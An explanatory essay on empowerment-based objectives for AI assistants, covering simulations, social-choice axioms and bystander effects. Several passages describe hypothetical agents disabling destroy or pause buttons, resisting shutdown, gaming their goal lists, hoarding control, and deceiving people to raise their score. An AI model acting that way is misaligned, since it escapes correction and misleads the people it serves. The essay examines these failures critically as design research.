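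The chain held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits and the floor 0.27 bits. Individual power averaged 1.23 bits. It can exceed empowerment because only the floor calculated from it has to be lower. The researchers then checked how often two measures ranked the same state best of the 50 in an environment, and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the measures.

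| Measures compared | Same best state | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 57.8% of environments | 0.75 |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 41.8% of environments | 0.62 |
| Empowerment and the floor | Not reported | 0.58 |

In these environments, the state with the highest floor also has the highest individual power, so the comparisons with the floor show how well individual power agrees with the other measures.

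The two measures agreed on the best state much more often than chance would predict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the agreement as close to a coin flip, but two measures choosing at random among 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, they usually made similar choices. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

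However, the simulation's conditions favoured agreement between empowerment and goal revelation, because every outcome was something the person might want and every person knew which action was best for their goal. Even so, the rank correlation between the two measures fell from 0.86 in worlds with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 in worlds with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation suggests that empowerment is a reasonable guide when most of what people can affect matters to them, but it doesn't show how often that is true of real software or real homes.

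### Counting only what matters

The simplest fix is to leave the useless switches out of the human's sensor, so that the agent counts only influence over things people care about. The switches would then add nothing to the human's empowerment, and the agent would make the room buttons work. But the designer would have to know in advance which features matter. If one of the switches turned out to control the heating, the agent would have no reason to keep it working.

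This change also doesn't solve the problem with the drinks machine, because people do care which drink they get. To detect the swap, the agent must have a list of goals and know which outcome goes with each.

### Choosing the list of goals

Individual power gives the right answer in both counterexamples because it starts with such a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the agent wouldn't need data about any particular person. Making this list is less demanding than working out what someone wants at the moment. But it still has to include the goals that matter, and the score depends on how finely the list divides them.

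Suppose an agent can unlock either a kitchen, where a person can make coffee, or a study, where they can do four different things. If the list of possible goals includes coffee as one goal, the kitchen is worth 0 bits and the study 2, so the agent unlocks the study. If the list has a separate goal for coffee in each of eight mugs, the kitchen is worth 3 bits and the agent unlocks it instead. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that including many variations of some goals, or making some goals much broader than others, can distort the measure in this way.

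They discuss avoiding the choice by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. On the panel with the seven switches, this would bring back the original problem. In three steps, the person could reach 64 arrangements of the switches but only five places. With no discount for delay, individual power would therefore be 6 bits with the switches working and 2.32 bits with the room buttons working, the same as under the original version of empowerment.

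Goal inference also needs a list of possible goals. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot receives a finite set of candidate goals and, for each one, a "policy bank" of ways a person might pursue it. The study assumes that people don't change their goal during a task. Assistance games, such as those in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also need an initial probability for each goal. Individual power requires the list and the model of human behaviour, but the agent doesn't have to decide which goal the person has, which makes this measure more demanding than empowerment but less demanding than goal inference.

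### Adding some inference

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent starts out ignorant of the person's goal and gradually learns about it. It would replace the plain sum in individual power with a weighted one:

$$\log_2\sum_g w_g\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $w_g$ is the agent's current belief that the person has goal $g$. If the weights stay equal, the agent tries to keep all the goals attainable. As it becomes more confident of the person's goal, it behaves more like an ordinary assistant. The designer can control how quickly it learns and how quickly it forgets.

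This would make the agent more useful when its beliefs are accurate, but it would also bring back the danger of acting on a bad guess. Suppose the person can reach any of the four rooms, and the agent is 97 per cent sure that they want the first one and gives each of the others 1 per cent. Closing the other three rooms permanently would lower the weighted score by only 0.04 bits, compared with 2 bits if the weights were equal. A confident agent would therefore close them off for a very small gain elsewhere, even though the person might have changed their mind or the agent might have misread them.

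Slow learning would limit this risk but also delay the benefit. How much inference to allow depends on how reliable the agent's model of people is, and empowerment was attractive partly because it avoided that question.

### When the agent can change its own list

Another problem arises if the agent can influence which goals are on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an agent maximising individual power could game its choice of goals. They leave the details and a proposed remedy to a companion manuscript.

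The formula suggests that the agent would gain by adding easy goals but not by removing difficult ones, because a goal that the person can't reach adds nothing to the sum. If the agent divided "have a cup of coffee" into 1,024 goals that differed only in where the cup stood on the table, and the person could attain all of them, individual power for those goals would rise from 0 to 10 bits, but the person would be no better off.

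The agent could also inflate its score by overestimating how competent people are. With an exponent of 2, raising the assumed chance of success from one half to certainty for every goal would add 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

A designer could set the list and the behaviour model and keep them outside the agent's control. The agent then couldn't change them directly, but it would still maximise a score that contains the designer's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham recommend "soft" maximisation partly for this reason. Their agent usually chooses actions with high scores but doesn't always choose the highest, which makes it less likely to exploit small errors in the measure.

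Even an accurate list wouldn't make individual power a safe objective. Heitzig and Potham find that their agent would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would often allow a pause button, but not if it expected people to press it too often. In one calculation, where the person has 100 bits of individual power with the agent's help and 90 without it, the agent allows pausing only if it expects to be paused in fewer than about one in eleven steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explicitly don't claim that any of the measures is safe to maximise on its own.

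### Measuring success instead of maximising it

Designers could also use these ideas to check a system without training it to raise the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that holds even when a path can satisfy several goals. Calculating it requires only the proportion of sessions in which users attained the goal they were pursuing and the average number of candidate goals that a session satisfied, both taken from the system's records. Dividing that average by the number of candidate goals gives the rate at which a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal.

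Suppose there are four candidate goals, users reach their goal in 90 per cent of sessions, and a session satisfies one goal on average. The chance rate is then 25 per cent, and the floor is 1.37 bits. An operator might treat a large drop in this figure as a warning that users' actions had become less connected to their goals.

The operator would still need to look at the success rate. If every session satisfied exactly one of the four goals but never the one the user wanted, the floor would be 0.42 bits, because consistently getting the wrong result also reveals something about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the figure as a reward, since a system trained to raise it could learn to distort the measurement. Records of what users did aren't enough to calculate the figure, because the operator also has to know what each user was trying to do, which may mean asking them.

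## Whether more influence is good for a person

Empowerment and individual power count different options, but an assistant built on either would treat more options as better for the person. Economists and philosophers have long asked whether that is true, especially of options people never use.

One argument that more influence is good for a person comes from autonomy, the idea that people should run their own lives. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher. We would think less of this outcome if we learned that her society had kept women out of most other jobs, or that an official had chosen for her, even if she would have picked teaching anyway. Standard economic theory cannot easily explain why, because it values a set of options by the best one in it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that on this view consumers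 who lost every option except their favourite would be just as well off. By the same standard, an assistant that correctly guessed what someone wanted and removed everything else would have done no harm.

Sen also separates negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, which is what a person can actually do. Someone who goes hungry because wages are low may suffer no interference, yet they aren't free from hunger. Human empowerment is closer to positive freedom, because injuries and locked doors reduce it, as interference by other people does. Sen's capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. (His "capability" is broader than Heitzig and Potham's, which is a probability.) Unlike empowerment, Sen's approach counts only what people value and have reason to value.

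### How it feels to have little influence

A different argument comes from psychology. Salge and Polani cite Martin Seligman's book *Helplessness* (1975) for the claim that people suffer mentally when the results of their actions seem random, or seem the same whatever they do. Empowerment is zero in both situations.

In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) tested a milder loss of influence. Twelve people steered a car along a randomly moving road on a phone. At each moment they could move the car left, move it right or leave it alone, which gives 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment if the controls work perfectly. In the second condition, random noise disturbed the car's position. The third added a delay of ten time steps, about 0.3 seconds. Each person drove for two minutes in every condition.

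| Condition | Empowerment | Liked it most | Liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.58 bits | 9 people | 1 person |
| Noise | 0.49 bits | 3 people | 4 people |
| Noise and delay | 0.06 bits | 0 people | 7 people |

Average frustration and time off the road both rose each time empowerment fell. People drove significantly better without disturbance than in either of the other conditions, where their performance was similar. They also coped differently with unreliable controls. Four moved their fingers nearly 20 per cent less, while three moved them at least 20 per cent more.

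The results support the idea that people dislike losing control, but all the drivers were trying to stay on the road, so their frustration may have come from failing to do so. The study also never gave drivers options they didn't need. It is therefore better evidence for restoring control that people are trying to use than for giving them more choices.

### Three axioms for counting

In a deterministic world, an agent that maximises empowerment ranks sets of distinguishable outcomes by size. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms lead to the same ranking. Write $A \succeq B$ when set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$, $\succ$ when it offers more, and $\sim$ when they offer the same. The axioms, as Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) sets them out in *Freedom of choice*, are:

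1. Indifference between no-choice situations: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$. If there is only one option, there is no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$. Two options offer more freedom than one.
3. Independence: if $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succeq B$ exactly when $A\cup\{x\} \succeq B\cup\{x\}$. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change their order.

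Comparing menus of drinks shows why these axioms lead to counting. By the first axiom, a menu with only tea offers as much freedom as one with only coffee. Adding water to both gives {tea, water} ∼ {coffee, water}. Similarly, {water} ∼ {juice}, and adding coffee to both gives {coffee, water} ∼ {coffee, juice}. So {tea, water} ∼ {coffee, juice}, and any two menus of two drinks offer equal freedom. Repeating the argument shows that the same is true of all menus of three drinks, and so on.

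The second axiom makes longer menus rank higher. Since {tea, coffee} ≻ {tea}, adding water to both gives {tea, coffee, water} ≻ {tea, water}, so every menu of three ranks above every menu of two. The same step works for menus of any length. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", but anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of the axioms or the assumption that the ranking is transitive.

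### Duplicates and dreadful options

The third axiom works poorly when options are near-duplicates. Suppose one town has only a red bus and another has only a train. Under the first axiom, they offer equal freedom. If both towns add a blue bus, the third axiom implies that they still do, although the first town now has two identical services and the second has two different ones. Klemisch-Ahlert reports that Pattanaik and Xu acknowledged that ignoring similarity was the axiom's main failure. They later proposed a ranking that accounts for similarity. Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) derives that ranking from the first axiom and modified versions of the other two.

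Klemisch-Ahlert proposes measuring the range of the options, so that a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the range of the existing ones. If a thermostat offers 18 and 24 degrees, adding 27 increases freedom but adding 21 does not. This prevents a designer from inflating the score with tiny variations, but someone who finds 18 too cold and 24 too hot would say that adding 21 does increase their freedom. The variance measure in *AvE* has a similar weakness.

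Empowerment can handle some duplicates without extra axioms, since outcomes that a person can't tell apart count as one. But people can easily tell a red bus from a blue one, even when the color doesn't matter, so a designer would have to decide which differences matter when choosing the human's sensor.

Worthless options are a problem for the first axiom. Klemisch-Ahlert compares a life with good nutrition and basic liberties to a life of starvation and severe restrictions. The axiom implies that a person whose only option is the first life has the same freedom as a person whose only option is the second. Klemisch-Ahlert considers giving each option a positive weight and adding up the weights, which satisfies the other two axioms. However, if a decent life has a weight of 1 and a dreadful one has 0.01, a choice among 101 dreadful lives ranks above a single decent life. Any positive weight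 leads to this result if there are enough bad options.

Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu in the same issue of the journal with *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. He holds that the freedom a menu offers depends on how we value its options, so three terrible options offer less freedom than three excellent ones. The philosopher Ian Carter defends a view closer to counting options. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom is valuable apart from the value of particular options, partly because we can't know in advance which ones we will need. He measures actions by their physical extent in space and time, so an action described in ten ways doesn't count as ten actions.

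Carter can accept that a dreadful option adds to someone's freedom without adding much to their life. This is a reasonable position about what freedom is, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should promote. Foster's survey suggests that counting options is the right guide when every possible order of preference is equally likely, because Kenneth Arrow's method for valuing options under uncertain preferences can then reduce to counting. Counting therefore suits an assistant that knows nothing about what people like, but one that knows some of their preferences, such as that they prefer not to starve, should do better by using that knowledge.

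### Can an extra option make someone worse off?

In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin questioned whether adding an option is good if nothing else changes. Choosing takes time and effort, people can blame us for what we could have avoided, and they can put pressure on us to use an option we never wanted. For example, employees who can't read email on holiday have an excuse for not replying. If they get a phone that receives email, they can still ignore it, but doing so now looks like a decision.

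A defender of monotonicity could argue that the employee has exchanged the option of being out of reach for a new one. This preserves the axiom but makes it much less useful, because the agent would have to distinguish silence from someone who can reply from silence from someone who can't. A sensor that records only whether they replied would not capture that difference.

The value of having more options also depends on who or what makes the final choice. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) considers someone who prefers $x$ to $y$. Having both options is better than having only $x$ if this person will choose and values freedom, but worse if a random device will choose. People's later choices are seldom random, but they may be impulsive or mistaken, and an assistant that expects this has a reason to offer fewer options. Several hard cases depend on how far it should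 act on that expectation.

### Binding oneself

Suppose someone being treated for a gambling problem asks an assistant to block betting sites for six months. The block removes an option, so an agent that maximised human empowerment would have no reason to agree. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon wouldn't change this. The person could already choose never to place a bet, so by this measure they already have all the options that abstaining would bring.

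A better model of the person's limits might help. Suppose they could save for any of three things, and blocking gambling sites raises their chance of success from 60 to 95 per cent. If the list of goals contains these three and "gamble tonight", individual power with an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay rises from 1.06 to 1.44 bits when the agent blocks the sites. If the list contains "gamble tonight" and only one savings goal, it falls from 0.44 to −0.15 bits. The result depends on how many goals that require money the designer included. The calculation would also give the agent a reason to block the sites for people who had never asked it to.

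Requiring consent would prevent that, but people who bind themselves may later withdraw it. If the person asks for the block on Monday and begs for access on Friday, the assistant must decide which request to follow. It could agree in advance to lift the block only after a week's notice. This seems sensible, though someone who has calmly changed their mind would also have to wait. The rule would have to override the agent's score, because lifting the block on Friday would increase the person's empowerment.

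Promises differ from treatment because other people respond to them. A landlord may let a flat only to someone who commits to a year's rent. With a long enough horizon, an agent would help its user sign the lease, since having a home opens up other options. But once the user has the keys, each payment only reduces what else they can buy. The agent would then have a reason to help them avoid paying, unless it expected the landlord to evict them or other landlords to hear about it. Breaking a promise to a friend who has since died may have no such consequences at any horizon. To respect that kind of promise, an assistant needs a reason other than preserving its user's options.

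### A harmful option that adds bits

An actor at the edge of a cliff can safely keep the option of jumping because it also decides whether to jump. This reasoning doesn't apply to human empowerment, because the agent chooses which options the human has, but the human chooses among them.

Suppose a person has four ways to spend each month's income, and an assistant can also show them a loan with ruinous interest. Anyone who takes the loan has no choices left in later months. Over one month, the offer raises the number of possible outcomes from four to five, which adds 0.32 bits of empowerment. Looking further ahead increases the gain. Over two months, there are 16 possible paths without the loan and 21 with it, which adds 0.39 bits. An offer the person can refuse never lowers their empowerment.

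The answer changes if the agent predicts what people will do. If half of those who see the offer accept it, those who see it have an average of 1 bit of empowerment in the following month, compared with 2 bits if they never see it. An agent that maximized this average would hide the loan. But it would have the same reason to hide anything that people often choose and that narrows their later options, such as having a child or joining a monastery. To treat these choices differently from the loan, someone has to judge which choices are harmful, and using empowerment as the objective was supposed to make that unnecessary.

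Accidents are easier to deal with, because nearly everyone agrees that falling off a cliff by mistake is bad. An agent with a realistic model of human clumsiness would keep people back from the edge without taking a view on what they should want.

In the loan example, the simplest fix is to ask people whether they want to see such offers. This takes little effort and respects those who have a good reason to borrow. But the people most likely to be harmed may also be the most likely to say yes.

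### A restriction that pays off later

Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation of their method, but they see no obstacle in principle to counting long-term effects. If a restriction now leads to more choice later, a longer horizon is the right fix.

Suppose someone is considering an evening course. If they skip it, they will have eight options at any time. If they take it, they will have one option for six months and 32 afterwards. An agent that looks five months ahead compares 3 bits with zero and advises against the course, while one that looks seven months ahead compares 3 bits with 5 and recommends it.

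The first problem is the amount of computation. With a choice of five actions each day, there are about $10^{126}$ possible sequences over 180 days. Salge and Polani suggest methods that work at several levels, so an agent might plan by month and leave the daily choices for later. It would then need to know which daily details it could safely ignore.

Prediction is also harder over long periods. Salge and Polani point out that an agent's ignorance reduces its estimate of empowerment just as real noise does. If a choice between two careers would give 1 bit of empowerment, but the agent's model predicts the result of each correctly only three times in four, the agent's estimate is 0.19 bits. An agent with a long horizon and a poor model might therefore still favour influence over the near future.

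Even with a good model, the agent would never have a reason to let the person settle on one choice. When the first course ended, it would look another seven months ahead and recommend a second course if that led to still more options. It would keep preparing the person for a life with more choices, so the person has to be able to say that they have enough. Consent carries little risk in this case, because someone who regrets enrolling can usually leave the course, and an assistant can ask again at the end of each one.

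### When the influence belongs to the assistant

If the agent will reliably carry out any of eight tasks on request, the person has 3 bits of empowerment, just as they would if they could do all eight alone. But the person who relies on the agent could no longer get any of the tasks done if the company that ran it closed.

A longer horizon helps only if the agent's model includes the possibility of withdrawal. Suppose the agent can either do the eight tasks or teach the person six of them, which would be worth 2.58 bits with or without the agent. If the person has a 2 per cent chance each month of permanently losing access to the agent, the chance of losing it within a year is about 22 per cent. Relying on the agent is then worth 2.35 bits on average, so teaching is better. But the agent could also raise that average by making its own withdrawal less likely, so a change meant to protect people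 from depending on it would give it another reason to resist being switched off.

A safer version would calculate what the person could do without the assistant and weight that separately. The assistant would then have a reason to teach, however long it expected to be available. It would need a model of how people learn skills and lose them through disuse, and it would need to know which skills people want to keep. Someone who can't see may have no interest in practising without a screen reader, and most of us rely on electricity without feeling disempowered. Too much weight on independence would make the assistant teach people who just want the job done.

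People may not notice which skills they are losing, so asking them which ones to protect may not be enough. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. The most common experience they recorded was feeling more able to shape one's own life. One business owner's chatbot failed to produce an investor presentation ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much overall.

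Many of the same people worried about becoming dependent. One man who used AI for data analysis had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Beacock and colleagues warn that people who feel more capable now may not be more capable in the long run. Their study can't determine whether they are, because it relied largely on users' own reports and did not test what users could do without the chatbot.

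People with unpredictable lives gained the most, including a woman with few other sources of support who used a chatbot as a trainer, nutritionist and adviser. Such users may benefit most from an assistant and also lose most if it disappears. If an assistant asks whether they want to rely on it only after they already do, they may no longer have a practical way to say no.

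## When an assistant affects several people

An assistant that gives one person more influence can take influence away from someone else. Suppose a hospital robot clears a nurse's path by pushing a trolley in front of a patient's door. If the robot's objective counts only the nurse's empowerment, the patient's loss of influence doesn't affect the robot's score.

Most experiments on empowering assistants include only one human, so they can't reveal this kind of harm. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second human, a bystander who shares the same small grid as the user and has their own goals. The assistant tries to help only the user. The two humans aren't rivals, since each earns a separate reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on the goal square at once.

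In one early layout, the assistant had to move boxes to help the user, and it left one blocking a hallway. This reduced the bystander's empowerment and reward. It happened whether the assistant maximised an estimate of the user's effective empowerment, the variance measure from *AvE*, or either of two measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

To say that an assistant disempowers someone, we need to say compared with what. Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over time, counting later moments less:

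$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t E_B(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $E_B$ is the bystander's empowerment, estimated as the information that one of the bystander's actions carries about their position three steps later when everyone else moves at random. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $J_B$ is lower under its learned policy than under a reference policy, which in the experiments is to act at random.

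The 2026 revision tests 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. According to an appendix, the second assistant observes the user's goal, so it may not have to infer anything. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

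| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The figures therefore range from 27 to 56 per cent for the empowerment objective, and from 27 to 96 per cent across both objectives. The standard errors are mostly about 5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The fall from 56 to 31 per cent is significant, as are the differences between the two objectives in the last two rows.

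Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. An assistant with a body also takes up space. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed that way.

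Freezing the bystander helped an assistant pursuing the user's goal, probably because a frozen bystander couldn't interfere. Yang and colleagues think an assistant pursuing empowerment had much less reason to freeze the bystander, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. So in these tests, pursuing the user's goal, the usual alternative to empowerment, was no safer for bystanders, and with the most powerful assistant it was much worse.

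These percentages depend on the reference policy. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. It wouldn't count if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander may also sometimes do so. That would lower the baseline in the last row, so the fall from 31 to 27 per cent doesn't show that the ability to freeze people is harmless.

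The program that generates the layouts boxes the user in and checks that the bystander can reach a goal, so the user usually needs help and the bystander usually has something to lose. The layouts are therefore not a sample of ordinary homes or hospitals. Both humans are simulated and follow fixed route-planning rules, whereas a real bystander might move the box back or complain.

### Counting the bystander too

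The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts in which each person had to collect a key before reaching the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

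It also significantly reduced the user's reward, while the bystander's reward rose. In the one layout Yang and colleagues illustrate, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user was still getting help, but less of it. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, which the researchers leave open. They used equal weights and say there is no established way to choose better ones. The assistant also has to know what each bystander could do, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

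### Two people and one doorway

Maximising the sum of people's empowerment can still favour one person heavily. Suppose a user and a bystander are in neighbouring rooms joined by a single doorway, and the assistant must place the user's equipment cabinet. Putting it in the doorway gives the user the most options but shuts the bystander in. Putting it by the far wall keeps it out of everyone's way but makes it less useful. Putting it beside the doorway leaves a narrow gap. Each person's options always work when chosen, so a person's empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of options they have.

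| Position of the cabinet | User's options | Bystander's options | Sum of empowerment | Minimum | Inequality-averse total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the doorway | 32 | 1 | 5 bits | 0 bits | −0.04 bits |
| Beside the doorway | 8 | 3 | 4.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.13 bits |
| By the far wall | 4 | 4 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The assistant chooses a different position under each rule. Under the sum, it chooses the doorway, as it would if it ignored the bystander. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of options, so doubling the user's options from 16 to 32 counts as much as doubling the bystander's from one to two.

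Under the minimum, the assistant chooses the far wall. This protects the bystander but disadvantages the user. If the bystander had four options whatever the assistant did, the assistant would have no reason to raise the user's options from four to a thousand.

The last column uses a formula from Heitzig and Potham that falls between the two:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $I_h$ is individual power, their score for how many candidate goals a person can attain, which equals empowerment in this example. The number $\xi$, which is 1 in the table, sets how much the total favours the people with the least power. With $\xi=0.1$ the cabinet would go in the doorway, as it does under the sum, and with $\xi=2$ it would go by the far wall, as it does under the minimum.

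### The properties behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham arrive at this formula by listing properties that a total should have. It should depend only on how much power each person has, not on who they are. It should rise whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any. Someone whose power doesn't change should have no effect on how the total ranks two situations. Adding a person with unlimited power should leave the total unchanged, which makes it a measure of how disempowered people are. Delaying everyone's goals equally shouldn't change the ranking.

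They also require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total, provided that the stronger person stays at least as powerful as the weaker one. They could instead have required that some losses to one person be too large to offset with any gain to another, equally powerful person. Either condition gives the same family of formulas. A final condition, about one person facing two unrelated situations, determines the logarithm on the outside of the formula.

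Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ others who have 1 bit of power each can make up for reducing one person's power from 1 bit to zero, as long as $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. They acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. But with $\xi=1$, their result protects a person against only one other. Raising two others from 1 bit to 3 would be enough to justify taking someone's last choice. Protecting one person against a thousand others would need a $\xi$ of about 10, and the total would then behave much like the minimum. The protection is stronger when the others already have more power. With $\xi=1$, more than 512 people with 10 bits each would have to gain to outweigh the same loss.

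### Adding power over time

The same approach extends to the future. The agent first adds up how disempowered people are at each moment from now on:

$$D=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

Its long-term score is then

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later moments, $\eta$ sets the aversion to uneven power over time, and $\rho$ sets the aversion to uncertainty. The axioms also allow versions that are indifferent to unevenness or even favour it. Heitzig and Potham choose this one because they want the agent to avoid sacrificing people at one time for people at another.

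With $\eta$ and $\rho$ equal to 1 and no discounting, two periods at 2 bits each score 1 bit. A period at zero followed by one at 6 bits scores −0.02 bits, although its average is higher. For the same reason, an even chance of zero or 6 bits over a single period scores 0.98 bits, less than a guaranteed 2 bits.

The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-term score and $\beta_r$ controls how strongly the agent favours high scores. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation, $\beta_r$ ended at 5. At that value, an action is 32 times as likely as one that scores 1 bit less. This soft maximisation makes the agent less likely to exploit errors in its model or in the formula.

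Softness has its own drawback, because the agent sometimes takes an action it rates lower. How often this happens depends on how the designer lists the actions. If one action is best and 320 others each score 1 bit less, the agent takes the best one only about 9 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham point out that an agent with access to a switch that destroys the world would have some chance of flipping it. They suggest the agent should plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, so that it stays away from such switches.

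### What the agent would probably do

Most of the predictions come from small worked examples or informal argument. An agent dividing a resource between two people would usually split it equally. If each unit gives a person 1 bit of power, splitting ten units evenly produces a combined value of 4 bits, while giving them all to one person produces about zero. But the agent would concentrate a resource that is useless in small amounts. If two patients need a medicine, there is only one course, and half a course does nothing, it would give the full course to one of them.

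Heitzig and Potham also expect the agent to commit publicly to how it will respond to commands, because people can reach more of their goals when they know what the agent will do. It would generally follow social norms for a similar reason. If drivers expect each other to keep right, an agent that drove on the left would cause crashes, which would reduce people's power.

The agent would hesitate to give people the means of harm. In one example from the 2025 paper, a person can reach about 100 goals, and the agent could give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. It would do so only if the chance of their taking the pill was below roughly one in a million at each step. The agent should be even more reluctant to give someone something that could harm others, because doing so could leave those others with much less power than the person who has it.

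The only simulation, in which a robot fetched a key and unlocked a door, included just one human, so it did not test fairness between people. Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs trials in large environments with real people, and independent attempts to find its faults.

An assistant built on this total would also treat its user like everyone else. That solves the bystander's problem, but few people would buy a personal assistant that gave them no priority. Heitzig and Potham mention that the formula could instead limit an assistant that otherwise works for one person. The assistant could take an action only if it expected people's long-term power to be at least as high as if today's total continued indefinitely.

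If the cabinet starts by the far wall, this rule would let the assistant move it beside the doorway, where the total is higher, but not into the doorway. I find this the more promising use because the assistant can still favour its user. However, the bystander would lose one of their four options, and the rule would not require the assistant to ask them.

### The agent's own power

Heitzig and Potham want their objective to manage the balance of power between humans and AI, but its formula includes only human power. The agent's own power matters only through its effects on people, so the agent could become much more powerful than they are as long as they also gained power.

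In an example from their 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a human can read. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box has ten switches and four are readable, the person has 12 switches after three boxes and the robot has 18. If the next box opened only after someone had flipped the unreadable switches, the robot would flip them too.

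Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, since the person is also gaining power. I think it is, because the person's position now depends on the robot continuing to work as intended. They propose having the agent assume a small chance, at every step, of becoming corrupted and starting to minimise human power. This might help, because the agent would then have a reason not to accumulate switches that a corrupted version of itself could use against people.

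### Who counts

The total covers everyone in the agent's model, so a person missing from the model has no weight. This is a practical problem for a robot that can't see who is behind the door it is blocking.

Another problem is that adding people lowers the total score. Two people with 3 bits each have a total score of 2 bits. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers it to 1.42, because everyone with limited power counts as somewhat disempowered. An agent that could affect the birth rate would therefore have a reason to reduce it. If people dropped out of the sum when they died, each death would raise the score. A designer could instead keep the dead in the sum at zero bits, so that killing someone would lower the score, but the agent would still have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham warn that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are both likely to cause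 difficulties at large scale.

### People who want different things

The agent handles conflict by averaging each person's chance of success over everything the others might want. Suppose two people share a heater with two settings, and each gets their way half the time when they disagree. Each then gets the setting they want 75 per cent of the time. With an exponent of 2 for individual power and $\xi=1$, the total is −0.83 bits. It falls to −1.32 if one person has sole control and rises to zero if each has their own heater. The agent would therefore prefer sharing to sole control, and would prefer removing the conflict to either, which seems right.

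But the calculation ignores how much each person cares. Someone who slightly prefers a cool room counts as much as someone who can't sleep in a warm one, unless the agent's model includes how lost sleep affects that person's other goals. The list may also include goals about other people. If one person might want to keep another out of a room, being able to do so adds to the first person's power. The other person's loss counts against this ability, but the wish to exclude them still counts in its favour. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't yet studied people's ability to influence one another's power.

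Deceiving people may also be useful to the agent. Heitzig and Potham give an example that can be pictured as two people arriving at a doorway from opposite sides, each of whom can push ahead or give way. If both push ahead, each gets what they want one time in six. If only one does, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in three. If both give way, each succeeds three times in four.

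A person who expects the other to push ahead does best to give way. The agent can therefore get both to give way by making each believe, falsely, that the other will push ahead. With the settings from the heater example, this scores −1.83 bits, compared with −3.32 if one person pushes ahead and both know it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the agent for any difference between what people believe about each other and what the agent expects. That would discourage this particular lie, but someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

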